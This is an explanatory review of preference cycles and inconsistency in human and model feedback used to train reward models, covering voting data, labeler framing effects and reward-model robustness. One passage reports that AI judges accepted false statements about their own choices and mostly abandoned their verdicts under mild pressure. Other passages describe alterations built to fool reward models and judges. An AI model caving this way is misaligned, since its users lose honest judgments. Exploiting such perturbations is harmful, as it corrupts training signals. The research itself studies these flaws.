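A group can form a preference cycle much more easily than an individual can. Suppose three labelers rank three answers to a question about a headache: a brief one, a thorough one, and a cautious one that recommends seeing a doctor.

| Labeler | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Thorough | Cautious |
| 2 | Thorough | Cautious | Brief |
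| 3 | Cautious | Brief | Thorough |

The three labelers prefer brief answers to thorough ones, thorough to cautious, and cautious to brief, each by two votes to one. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle. Nobody has made a mistake or changed their mind, and asking the same three people again would give the same result.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head to head. If there are no ties, a group without one must have a cycle in its majority preferences. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 74% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service.

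Some elections lack a Condorcet winner only because of ties. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) analyses a varied collection of elections, of which 86% have a Condorcet winner and another 8% have an option that beats or ties every rival. In the remaining 6%, every option loses outright to some other option, which is possible only if there is a cycle. For elections that rank cities, the corresponding figure is 35%. These figures are minimums for the share of elections with cycles, because an election with a Condorcet winner can still have a cycle among the losing options.

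Cycles do therefore occur in groups, but how often depends greatly on who is voting and on what. Public elections, with many voters and few candidates, almost always have a candidate who would beat each of the others head to head.

### Why a reward model cannot represent a cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can capture a group's preferences if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. By their definition, a reward model captures the group's preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher score. This is a weaker requirement than the Bradley–Terry model's, in which the scores must also predict the size of the majority.

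When no pair is tied, a reward model can score the majority's preferred answer higher in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. No set of scores can represent a cycle, but if there is no cycle, the answers can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it, and any scores that decrease down the ranking will work.

A test for intransitive choices only needs to look for cycles of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Longer cycles can be reduced to three in the same way.

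Liu and colleagues then ask how likely a cycle is when $m$ labelers judge $n$ answers to a prompt. They assume that

- there are at least three labelers, and each has a strict ranking of all $n$ answers;
- labelers draw their rankings independently from the same distribution;
- this distribution either makes all rankings equally likely or follows a Luce model, in which each answer has a weight and a labeler fills the ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining answers with probability proportional to their weights;
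- the weights stay between two fixed positive limits, however many answers there are.

Under these assumptions,

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. In the Luce version they depend on the number of labelers and the limits on the weights. As the number of answers grows, a cycle becomes almost certain.

For example, with three labelers and equally likely rankings, any three answers have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, because 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce one. If we split 150 answers into 50 separate groups of three, the chance that none of the groups forms a cycle is $(17/18)^{50}$, or about 6%, and cycles can also form among answers from different groups.

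### How far real feedback meets the assumptions

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will very probably fail to capture human preferences, and that developers should model pairwise preferences directly, an approach that belongs with the remedies discussed later. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion. In the Luce model, a randomly chosen labeler ranks answer $i$ above answer $j$ with probability

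$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j},$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with each answer's score equal to the logarithm of its weight. A reward model could therefore represent the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population.

Suppose three answers have weights of 4, 2 and 1. In the population, the first beats the second two-thirds of the time, the second beats the third two-thirds of the time, and the first beats the third 80% of the time, so the majority preferences don't form a cycle. A panel of three labelers will still produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, and a panel of 101 will do so less than once in a thousand. If the weights are all equal, larger panels don't remove the cycles, but the population is evenly split on every pair, so there is no majority preference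 for a reward model to get wrong.

Such cycles also differ from panel to panel, so a reward model that smooths them out loses little. The cycle in the headache example would be more serious if the three labelers represented three equally large groups in the population, because it would then persist in a panel of any size. The Luce model assumes that such groups don't exist, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how common they are.

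The equal-rankings version is easier to test, and real votes contradict it. With three candidates and a very large electorate, it implies that about 9% of elections have no Condorcet winner, and the figure rises with more candidates. In the American and Scottish elections, the rates were 0.4% and 1.3%. These low rates don't contradict the Luce version, which predicts a winner nearly every time when the weights are unequal and there are many voters.

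Feedback on language models departs from the theorem's assumptions in other ways. Labelers usually compare two answers without ranking the rest, many declare ties, and different people judge different pairs. The limits on the weights are less of a problem. Terrible answers may violate them, but a cycle among the decent answers is still a cycle in the full set, so the theorem requires only a large supply of answers of roughly similar appeal, which a language model can easily produce.

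### Counting cycles in human preference data

Counting majority cycles among answers requires at least three answers to the same prompt, comparisons of all three pairs, and several people judging each pair. Few public datasets have this structure. The largest public preference datasets come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous answers from two language models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that each of its prompts receives only one judgment. Researchers can therefore look for cycles only among models, after pooling votes over many prompts and people.

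*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists an apparent preference cycle among three older models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, chatglm-6b and gpt4all-13b-snoozy, although a different model in the data beats all the others. A single cycle could easily be sampling noise.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tests whether chance alone explains the inconsistency in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithms of the odds must sum to zero around any closed loop of comparisons. Xing splits the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a leftover that they cannot. The leftover made up 4.2% of the total variation, against an average of 2.5% in simulations where it arose only by chance ($p = 0.008$). The excess is real but tiny. After correction for noise, using scores loses about 0.0013 bits per comparison, where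 one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Xing also warns that pooling votes over prompts and people can produce such a pattern by itself.

This kind of leftover can exist without a majority cycle. In an example adapted from Xing, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. The majorities rank A first, B second and C third. But if every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by total wins, and it puts B first because B's many wins against C give it a higher total than A. A reward model can therefore choose the wrong winner even when the data contain no cycles, and counting cycles would not detect the problem.

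Votes on Chatbot Arena can also depart from what a single score per model predicts without forming a cycle. In 1.8 million votes on 129 models, Bakshi and colleagues find that related models beat each other by wider margins than their scores imply. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their records against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because related models differ in only a few details, so voters agree more about which is better. Flexible statistical models that can represent cycles improved the prediction of new votes by at most 0.02% overall, and did worse than plain scores on pairs of language models that were not in their training data.

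Researchers who wanted cyclic data for training had to construct it. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes building cycles from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 rated on several criteria. The method switches criteria between comparisons, so that A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. The four resulting datasets, of 216 to 363 items each, are useful for checking whether a model can learn a cycle, but not for estimating how often labelers would form one.

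*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) says that collective preferences are "often" intransitive, which is more than the counts for language models support. Aggregate cycles are still better supported than individual ones. They need only ordinary disagreement, and they appear in real elections and polls, whereas the best evidence for individual cycles comes from a minority of people facing specially constructed gambles. A fairly simple experiment could measure both in the setting that matters for reward learning. Each member of a panel would compare every pair among three or more answers to the same prompt, and do so twice.

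## Framing, order and repetition effects in human feedback

Preference cycles arise when someone's answers to different questions conflict. A more basic check for incoherence is to ask the same question twice, with different wording, in a different order or on another day. If the answer changes, the person may not have had a settled preference.

Many psychologists think people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, out of whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish such a constructed preference from a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no opinion. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference still carries some information about what a person cares about. The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on some political issues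 correlated only weakly with their earlier answers.

### Framing and order in surveys

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Only 22% of them chose the certain option when it was worded as 400 people dying. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people in the experiment would have chosen differently under the other wording.

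The order of questions can have a similar effect. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was. Half were asked about Clinton first. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* reports that 50% of this half said yes about Clinton, compared with 57% of those asked first about Gore, whom more people trusted. *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling* shows that if everyone had come to the interview with fixed answers to both questions, the share saying yes to both would have been the same in either order.

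Order effects vary in size. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes a December 2008 poll in which 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going if they had just answered a question about George W. Bush, compared with 78% otherwise. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, varied the order of two questions about political solidarity in a panel of 874 Germans and found no effect.

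People may keep an answer for a while once they have constructed it. According to *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory*, people who answer one question, then another, then the first again typically give the same answer to the first question both times. *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2017) disputes this, based on an experiment in which 325 people answered a different question in between. Repeating a question in the same sitting partly tests whether people remember their first answer, so a good test of stability needs a delay.

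### Asking again after a delay

Few studies of AI feedback include such a test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Participants could say that the answers were about the same, so some of the remaining 32% may have changed to a tie rather than to the other answer.

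Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, collected many more repeats, but they asked which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, not which chatbot answer was better. Researchers use this kind of survey to teach AI systems moral preferences. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the cases came up in every session. In the larger study, 82 participants departed from their own usual answer 12–14% of the time on the three controversial cases, and at most 1% of the time on the three uncontroversial ones. Mistaken clicks probably don't explain the gap, because a pop-up asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. Participants changed their answers more often on cases they found difficult.

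Both studies suggest that people are fairly stable when one option seems clearly better, and much less so on close calls.

### Similar prompts, different scores

Public feedback datasets rarely record the same person judging the same thing twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two of them for near-repeats. In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the replies. In PluriHarms (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to find prompts with similar meanings that one person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

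Neither figure is an error rate, because many of the pairs were not repeats. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the others, the person may have preferred one reply. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. In an appendix, the same similarity threshold applied to a wider pool of PRISM ratings gives 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent.

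The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Its similarity threshold was 0.7, looser than the 0.9 used for PRISM, where 1 means identical. Only seven pairs of prompts passed it, and the 673 observations are different people's ratings of those seven pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. About two-thirds of the 240 inconsistent ratings come from those four pairs, where a difference of 15 points may be correct.

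The other three pairs are closer to a framing test, since Ghafouri and colleagues considered them equivalent:

| Subject of the two prompts | People | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
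| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one of the two reactor prompts 100 and the other 0.

Even these pairs are not exact paraphrases. In the first pair, one prompt is about senior executives' degrees and the other is about where the chief executive studied, so they are alike only in being harmless. In the second, one prompt includes a statement that the researcher will not exploit any weaknesses, while the other includes a request for detailed steps. A careful rater could see a difference there, but a single researcher decided that no difference mattered. PluriHarms also has no repeat ratings of an identical prompt by the same person. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 16.7% comes from the wording and how much would appear on any second rating.

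In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone scored the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 and then 15. A third scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They based this partly on the content, reasoning that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so the counts reflect their judgment as much as the annotators' states of mind. The 44 cases also don't show how common such swings are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ones.

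They also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of reworded prompts. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between wordings, but only one of the two shifts was statistically significant. Two participants (about 13%) changed their rating by 15 points or more on either pair. It is hard to see how so few large changes could produce such a large average shift, and the survey adds little to the case.

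### The claim that one harm label in five would flip

Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't need repeats or paraphrases. For each person and each theme, such as privacy, they compared the spread of the person's ratings with the spread expected from an equally large random set of that person's ratings. Someone who rates a mild question about privacy 10 and a severe one 90 therefore counts as inconsistent, even though PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts. Even by this measure, most annotators were more consistent than chance.

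The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and calling the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Out of 150 prompts, 17 is about 11%, and only the two counts added together come close to 18.6%. Some verdicts would change with any smaller pool, because PluriHarms is weighted toward borderline prompts and a panel of five is small. Drawing from a random half of the annotators would show how many verdicts change for this reason.

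The simulation suggests that the choice of annotators matters for borderline prompts. It can't show that filtering improves the labels, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

### The position of an answer

Labelers usually see two answers side by side or one after the other, so position could affect every comparison they make. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Participants preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

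The question-and-answer network Stack Exchange provided a cleaner test of order effects in August 2009, when it stopped listing answers with equal scores from oldest to newest and began to shuffle them. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compares votes before and after the change and finds that an older answer was up to 30% more likely to receive a vote when it always came first than when the order was random.

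The evidence is less clear for human feedback on AI output. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second of two responses in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later response may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The second response also scored higher more often, by a similar margin, when annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness. A real difference in quality would explain this at least as well as an order effect. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect among 369 people judging AI debates about detective stories. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each of the four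 stories had a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories may account for some of the gap.

### Swapping people's choices

In a 2005 experiment, psychologists asked people to choose between two faces and then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many then explained a choice they had not made. The psychologists called this choice blindness. Wu tested whether it also happens when people label chatbot answers.

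Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. After each of ten comparisons, participants saw a new page with one response under a heading that identified it as their choice, and were asked why they had chosen it. In four of the ten cases, the page showed the response they had rejected. It did not show the other response or indicate whether the displayed response was A or B.

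Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus, the morning star. The page instead showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu had language models sort the explanations by the text they seemed to describe:

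| What the explanation referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The response the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The swapped response | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific enough to tell | 35.5% |

The swap tested whether participants would recognise the wrong text a moment after choosing and say so. They had made their choices with both responses in front of them, so the result does not show that 91% of the choices were arbitrary. A person can have good reasons for preferring one of two unfamiliar paragraphs and still not remember exactly which one it was. In about a third of the swaps, the explanation fitted the original choice better than the text on the screen, so those participants had retained some of their original judgment.

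Participants who did not object may still have noticed the swaps. Nine never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed that the website had made a mistake, or not thought it their place to complain. Wu also cites a study of pupil responses suggesting that some people notice such swaps without reporting them. Finding out whether the original choices were arbitrary would require showing people the same pairs again to see whether they chose the same way, which Wu lists as future work.

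An ordinary labelling site stores the choice when the person clicks, and nobody swaps it afterwards, which is another reason the 91% is not an error rate for preference data. The finding would matter more if a system told people what they had chosen and then asked for further judgments, because a false report of someone's preference can change the preference. In earlier experiments that Wu describes, people's later choices between faces tended to follow the swapped choice, and secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

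### Swapping a model judge's choices

Some developers use a language model in place of the human labeler. Wu gave 15 such models the same kind of test. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice. Wu then congratulated it on preferring the other response and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%.

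Unlike the human participants, the models still had both responses and their own explanation in the conversation. To see how much the explanation helped, Wu reran the test with only A or B as the first answer. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement in 52% of cases, up from 1.5%, and three other models did significantly worse. Six stayed nearly perfect, probably because they could work out their preference again from the responses.

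Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. In another condition, the message correctly described the model's choice but said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models Wu properly tested this way, the median model switched 91% of the time. A model can therefore abandon its choice under mild pressure even when correctly told what it chose. All 15 models predate the strongest systems of late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

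### How a reward model hides bad labels

In the third experiment, Wu tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, reversed the winner and loser in a random share of them, and trained reward models on the altered set. The test comparisons kept their original labels.

Reversing a small share of the labels hardly changed accuracy, meaning how often the model scores the preferred response higher. For the smaller of two models, with 86 million parameters, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels and by 4.5 points at 30%. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved with about 16% of the labels reversed in the smaller model, and with about 33% reversed in the larger one, which has two billion parameters.

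The Bradley–Terry model explains most of this. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer A to B, and someone reverses a random share $s$ of the labels. The share of labels that favour A is then

$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If 80% of people prefer A and 20% of the labels are wrong, the share of labels favoring A, $p'$, is 68%. The score gap that fits the labels falls from 1.39 to 0.75, but A still scores higher. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay the same while the gap nearly halves. Random reversals shrink a majority but don't overturn it as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

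Wu then checked whether the weaker signal would affect a policy. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 responses with a language model and selected the one that a corrupted reward model scored highest. An uncorrupted reward model, which stood in for human judgment, then scored the selected responses. The benefit of selection shrank as the labels got worse, and disappeared when half of them were wrong. Yet the corrupted models' scores for the selected responses kept rising as the number of responses per prompt increased, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

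The effect of label errors also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps, the signal almost disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. If people are least consistent on close calls, as the repeat tests suggest, their errors are concentrated in the comparisons where errors weaken the signal most. But Wu reversed every comparison in the targeted group, whereas someone who is unsure would get only some of them wrong. The experiment shows how sensitive reward models are to such errors, but doesn't measure how many errors real labels contain.

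### Do the errors average out?

The standard defence of human feedback is that individual labels don't need to be reliable, because a reward model learns from many thousands of them. The formula above supports this when errors are random. With enough labels, a developer who knows the error rate can even recover the original majority. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this defence. They say that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it is reasonable to treat that as a weak preference for A and train on it.

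They reply that some errors lean in one direction. Suppose 45% of people prefer A, and a phrase in A persuades 15% of the others to choose it and puts nobody off A. A then wins about 53% of the labels. Collecting ten times as many labels would only make the developer more confident in the wrong winner.

The three pairs of prompts from PluriHarms show that averaging people's ratings can either remove an inconsistency or preserve it. More than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points between the two reverse-engineering prompts, but the changes cancelled out and the average moved by only about one point. A similar share changed their rating that much between the two reactor prompts, but there the average fell by 15 points, so averaging would have preserved the inconsistency.

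Ghafouri and colleagues put more weight on a different result. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did, which they take as evidence that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive. But this compares different people rather than judgments by the same person, so the less consistent annotators may simply be more lenient, or better at telling mild prompts from severe ones. It also doesn't show which half's ratings are more accurate.

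Whether a bias survives averaging also depends on what information the reward model receives. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it usually has no information about where the answer appeared on the labeller's screen. If the labelling site shuffles the order, a habit of choosing the first answer makes every preference look weaker, but it can't teach the reward model to favour any particular kind of answer. If one model's answers always appear in the same position, the habit can teach the reward model to favour or penalise that model's style.

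A bias caused by the text itself is harder to remove than one caused by the order of the answers, because the reward model sees the same text as the labeler. Shuffling the answers doesn't help if people choose one because it sounds confident, or because a phrase makes a request seem less dangerous. The reward model can learn to favour that feature, as it can with flattery, and pass the bias on to the policy.

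## Incoherence in reward models, model judges and model forecasts

A reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences, so when people's preferences are cyclic, training turns them into a ranking or a near-tie. This hides the contradiction, much as it hides mislabelled comparisons. But a model judge that compares responses in pairs can have cyclic preferences of its own.

A reward model's preferences can still be inconsistent when the wording of an answer changes. Suppose it scores answer A at 2.0, B at 1.5, C at 1.0, and a paraphrase of A at 0.5. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to the reworded A. These scores rank the four texts consistently, but the preferences form a cycle if A and its paraphrase are treated as the same answer. A coherence test therefore has to vary the wording while keeping the content the same.

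### Rewording what a reward model scores

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested seven leading reward models and three model judges this way. They applied 28 kinds of alteration to items from RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Some alterations follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text or adding "and true is true" five times at the end. Others imitate everyday noise by adding typos, paraphrasing by machine, translating the text into Spanish and back, or converting it to speech and back. The rest target particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program.

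Stray quotation marks make a response look worse, so they might justify a lower score. Wu and colleagues therefore made most changes to both responses in the same way and checked only whether the better one still scored higher.

Accuracy fell for models of every type and size, in many cases below the 50% that guessing would give. For example, in RewardBench's mathematics items, every correct solution has its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%, so the models had been relying partly on the format. Of the seven reward models, the one that was most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

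A fall in accuracy understates how many verdicts changed. If rewording turns 20 of 100 verdicts from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 15 points although 25 verdicts changed. But some of the alterations are poor tests of coherence. One adds the comment "bad" to each line of the correct program and "good" to each line of the incorrect one, and a trusting reader might take those comments as evidence. Plain paraphrase is a fairer test. It lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points, depending on the subject, for a standard reward model that Wu and colleagues trained.

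They then tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording. Their standard training minimises the squared difference between the model's score $r(x,y)$, for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and a human rating $s$. The new version adds a penalty when a response and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ receive different scores:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

The constant $\alpha$, set to 10, controls how much the penalty counts. The table shows how often each model scored the better response higher.

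| Subject | Standard training, original items | Standard training, altered items | Paraphrase training, original items | Paraphrase training, altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

On difficult chat, the accuracy lost when items were altered fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points, but about half of that improvement arose because accuracy on the original items fell by 4.2 points. On safety, the new model was less accurate on both the original and the altered items. Although it was trained on paraphrases, the accuracy it lost on paraphrases of difficult chat fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and most of the gain came from alterations that were not in its training data. Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to choose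 the best of 64 responses. A language model judge preferred the responses chosen by the paraphrase-trained model in up to 59% of cases.

The models in these tests were leaders in early 2025, so the exact percentages are now out of date. Outside researchers could also test only public reward models, and no major laboratory had openly released one by then, according to Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*.

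### The greatest thing and the worst thing

Christian, Kirk and colleagues changed the question rather than the answer. They used ten public reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment, and each model had a vocabulary of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. One small model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence.

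When the prompt was positive, the scores were more spread out among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones, and a negative prompt reversed this. Christian and colleagues liken the reversal to framing effects in people. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a wider spread means firmer predicted preferences, so the reward model predicts firm preferences among plausible answers to the question and weak ones among the rest. That may be sensible, since someone looking for the greatest thing has little reason to rank the terrible ones. The result shows that the scores don't measure how good things are on a fixed scale, but it is weak evidence that the models' preferences are inconsistent.

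A follow-up paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), used 27 positive and 27 negative prompts to compare reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of language models, with ones built on Google's Gemma. The framing had the expected effect on words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The Gemma-based models ranked these words higher than the Llama-based ones did as answers about the greatest thing, and lower as answers about the worst thing.

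For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, however, whichever family ranked them higher as the greatest thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing. Part of a word's score may therefore not depend on the question. But these are differences between two families of models, so they don't measure how often any one model contradicts itself. Someone could also consistently believe that authority is behind both the best and the worst things in the world.

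The same research shows more clearly that two reward models can learn from the same people's preferences, be free of cycles, and still produce different rankings of what those people value. One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based one gave them to versions of "Freedom". The choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variation between reward models in how they ranked tokens.

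### How often model judges cycle

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' answers to the same instructions. They took three chatbots at a time, had the judge compare each pair of answers twice in each order, and averaged the results.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions produced a cycle. The rate was highest when the three chatbots were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions, whichever chatbots it compared. Flipping a coin for each pair would give 25%, so this judge was barely more consistent than chance. On more than 96% of instructions, reordering the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts.

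These cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues pooled the GPT-4-Turbo verdicts over all instructions. Among 20 chatbots, no three formed a cycle in their overall win rates. A few such cycles appeared when the researchers made only one comparison per pair, with the two responses in random order, instead of averaging over both orders.

The pooled results still departed slightly from the Bradley–Terry rule. One chatbot tied with GPT-4o, so under the rule both should have beaten Claude 3 Opus equally often. GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time and the other chatbot 72%. Small departures like this can change the rankings on a leaderboard that compares every chatbot with one fixed opponent. When the researchers used each of the 20 chatbots as the opponent in turn, only 20% kept the same rank throughout.

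*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three other judges on questions, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange, that need detailed answers. Each judge made each comparison three times, and the majority verdict was used.

| Judge | Comparisons | Triples that form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | Any | 25% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 4.0–8.5% |
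| GPT-4o | Detailed answers to questions | 4.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Detailed answers to questions | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Detailed answers to questions | 15.3% |

The rates for the two tasks are not directly comparable, because close answers produce more cycles than clearly unequal ones. In the second task, Llama-4-Scout and Gemini-2.5-flash cycled two to three times as often as GPT-4o despite being newer, so newer models do not always cycle less. Much stronger models have since replaced all five judges, so these rates show that competent judges can cycle but do not reliably indicate how often the best judges of late 2026 do.

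Jahan and colleagues also altered the answers without changing their meaning. Replacing important words with synonyms lowered GPT-4o's agreement with human verdicts by less than 3%, while small spelling changes lowered it by about 11%. They chose the alterations to fool a different, much smaller model, so searching for ones that fool GPT-4o itself might have lowered agreement further.

### Choices between gambles

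Song and colleagues tested 20 language models against choice axioms, formal conditions such as transitivity that consistent choices must meet. They gave the models Tversky's gambles and similar ones, and read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output, so there was no sampling error as there is in experiments on people.

Each model faced five sets of gambles in six formats, for a total of 30 conditions. A model passed a test in a condition only if all ten triples of gambles passed. Models passed the test of weak stochastic transitivity in between 9 and all 30 of their conditions. Of the 6,000 individual triples, 330 (5.5%) formed a cycle, and about two-thirds of these cycles went in the direction that Tversky described in people. Models passed the weak transitivity test more often when the odds appeared as percentages (78% of conditions) than when they appeared as fractions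 (70%).

Some passes on the mixture-of-rankings test are weak evidence of coherent preferences, because probabilities near 0.5 satisfy the test without expressing any preference. Raising a model's temperature flattens its probabilities, which makes its output more random. An increase from 0.2 to 2.0 raised the average number of passes from 25.2 to 28.1, which Song and colleagues attribute to probabilities moving towards 0.5.

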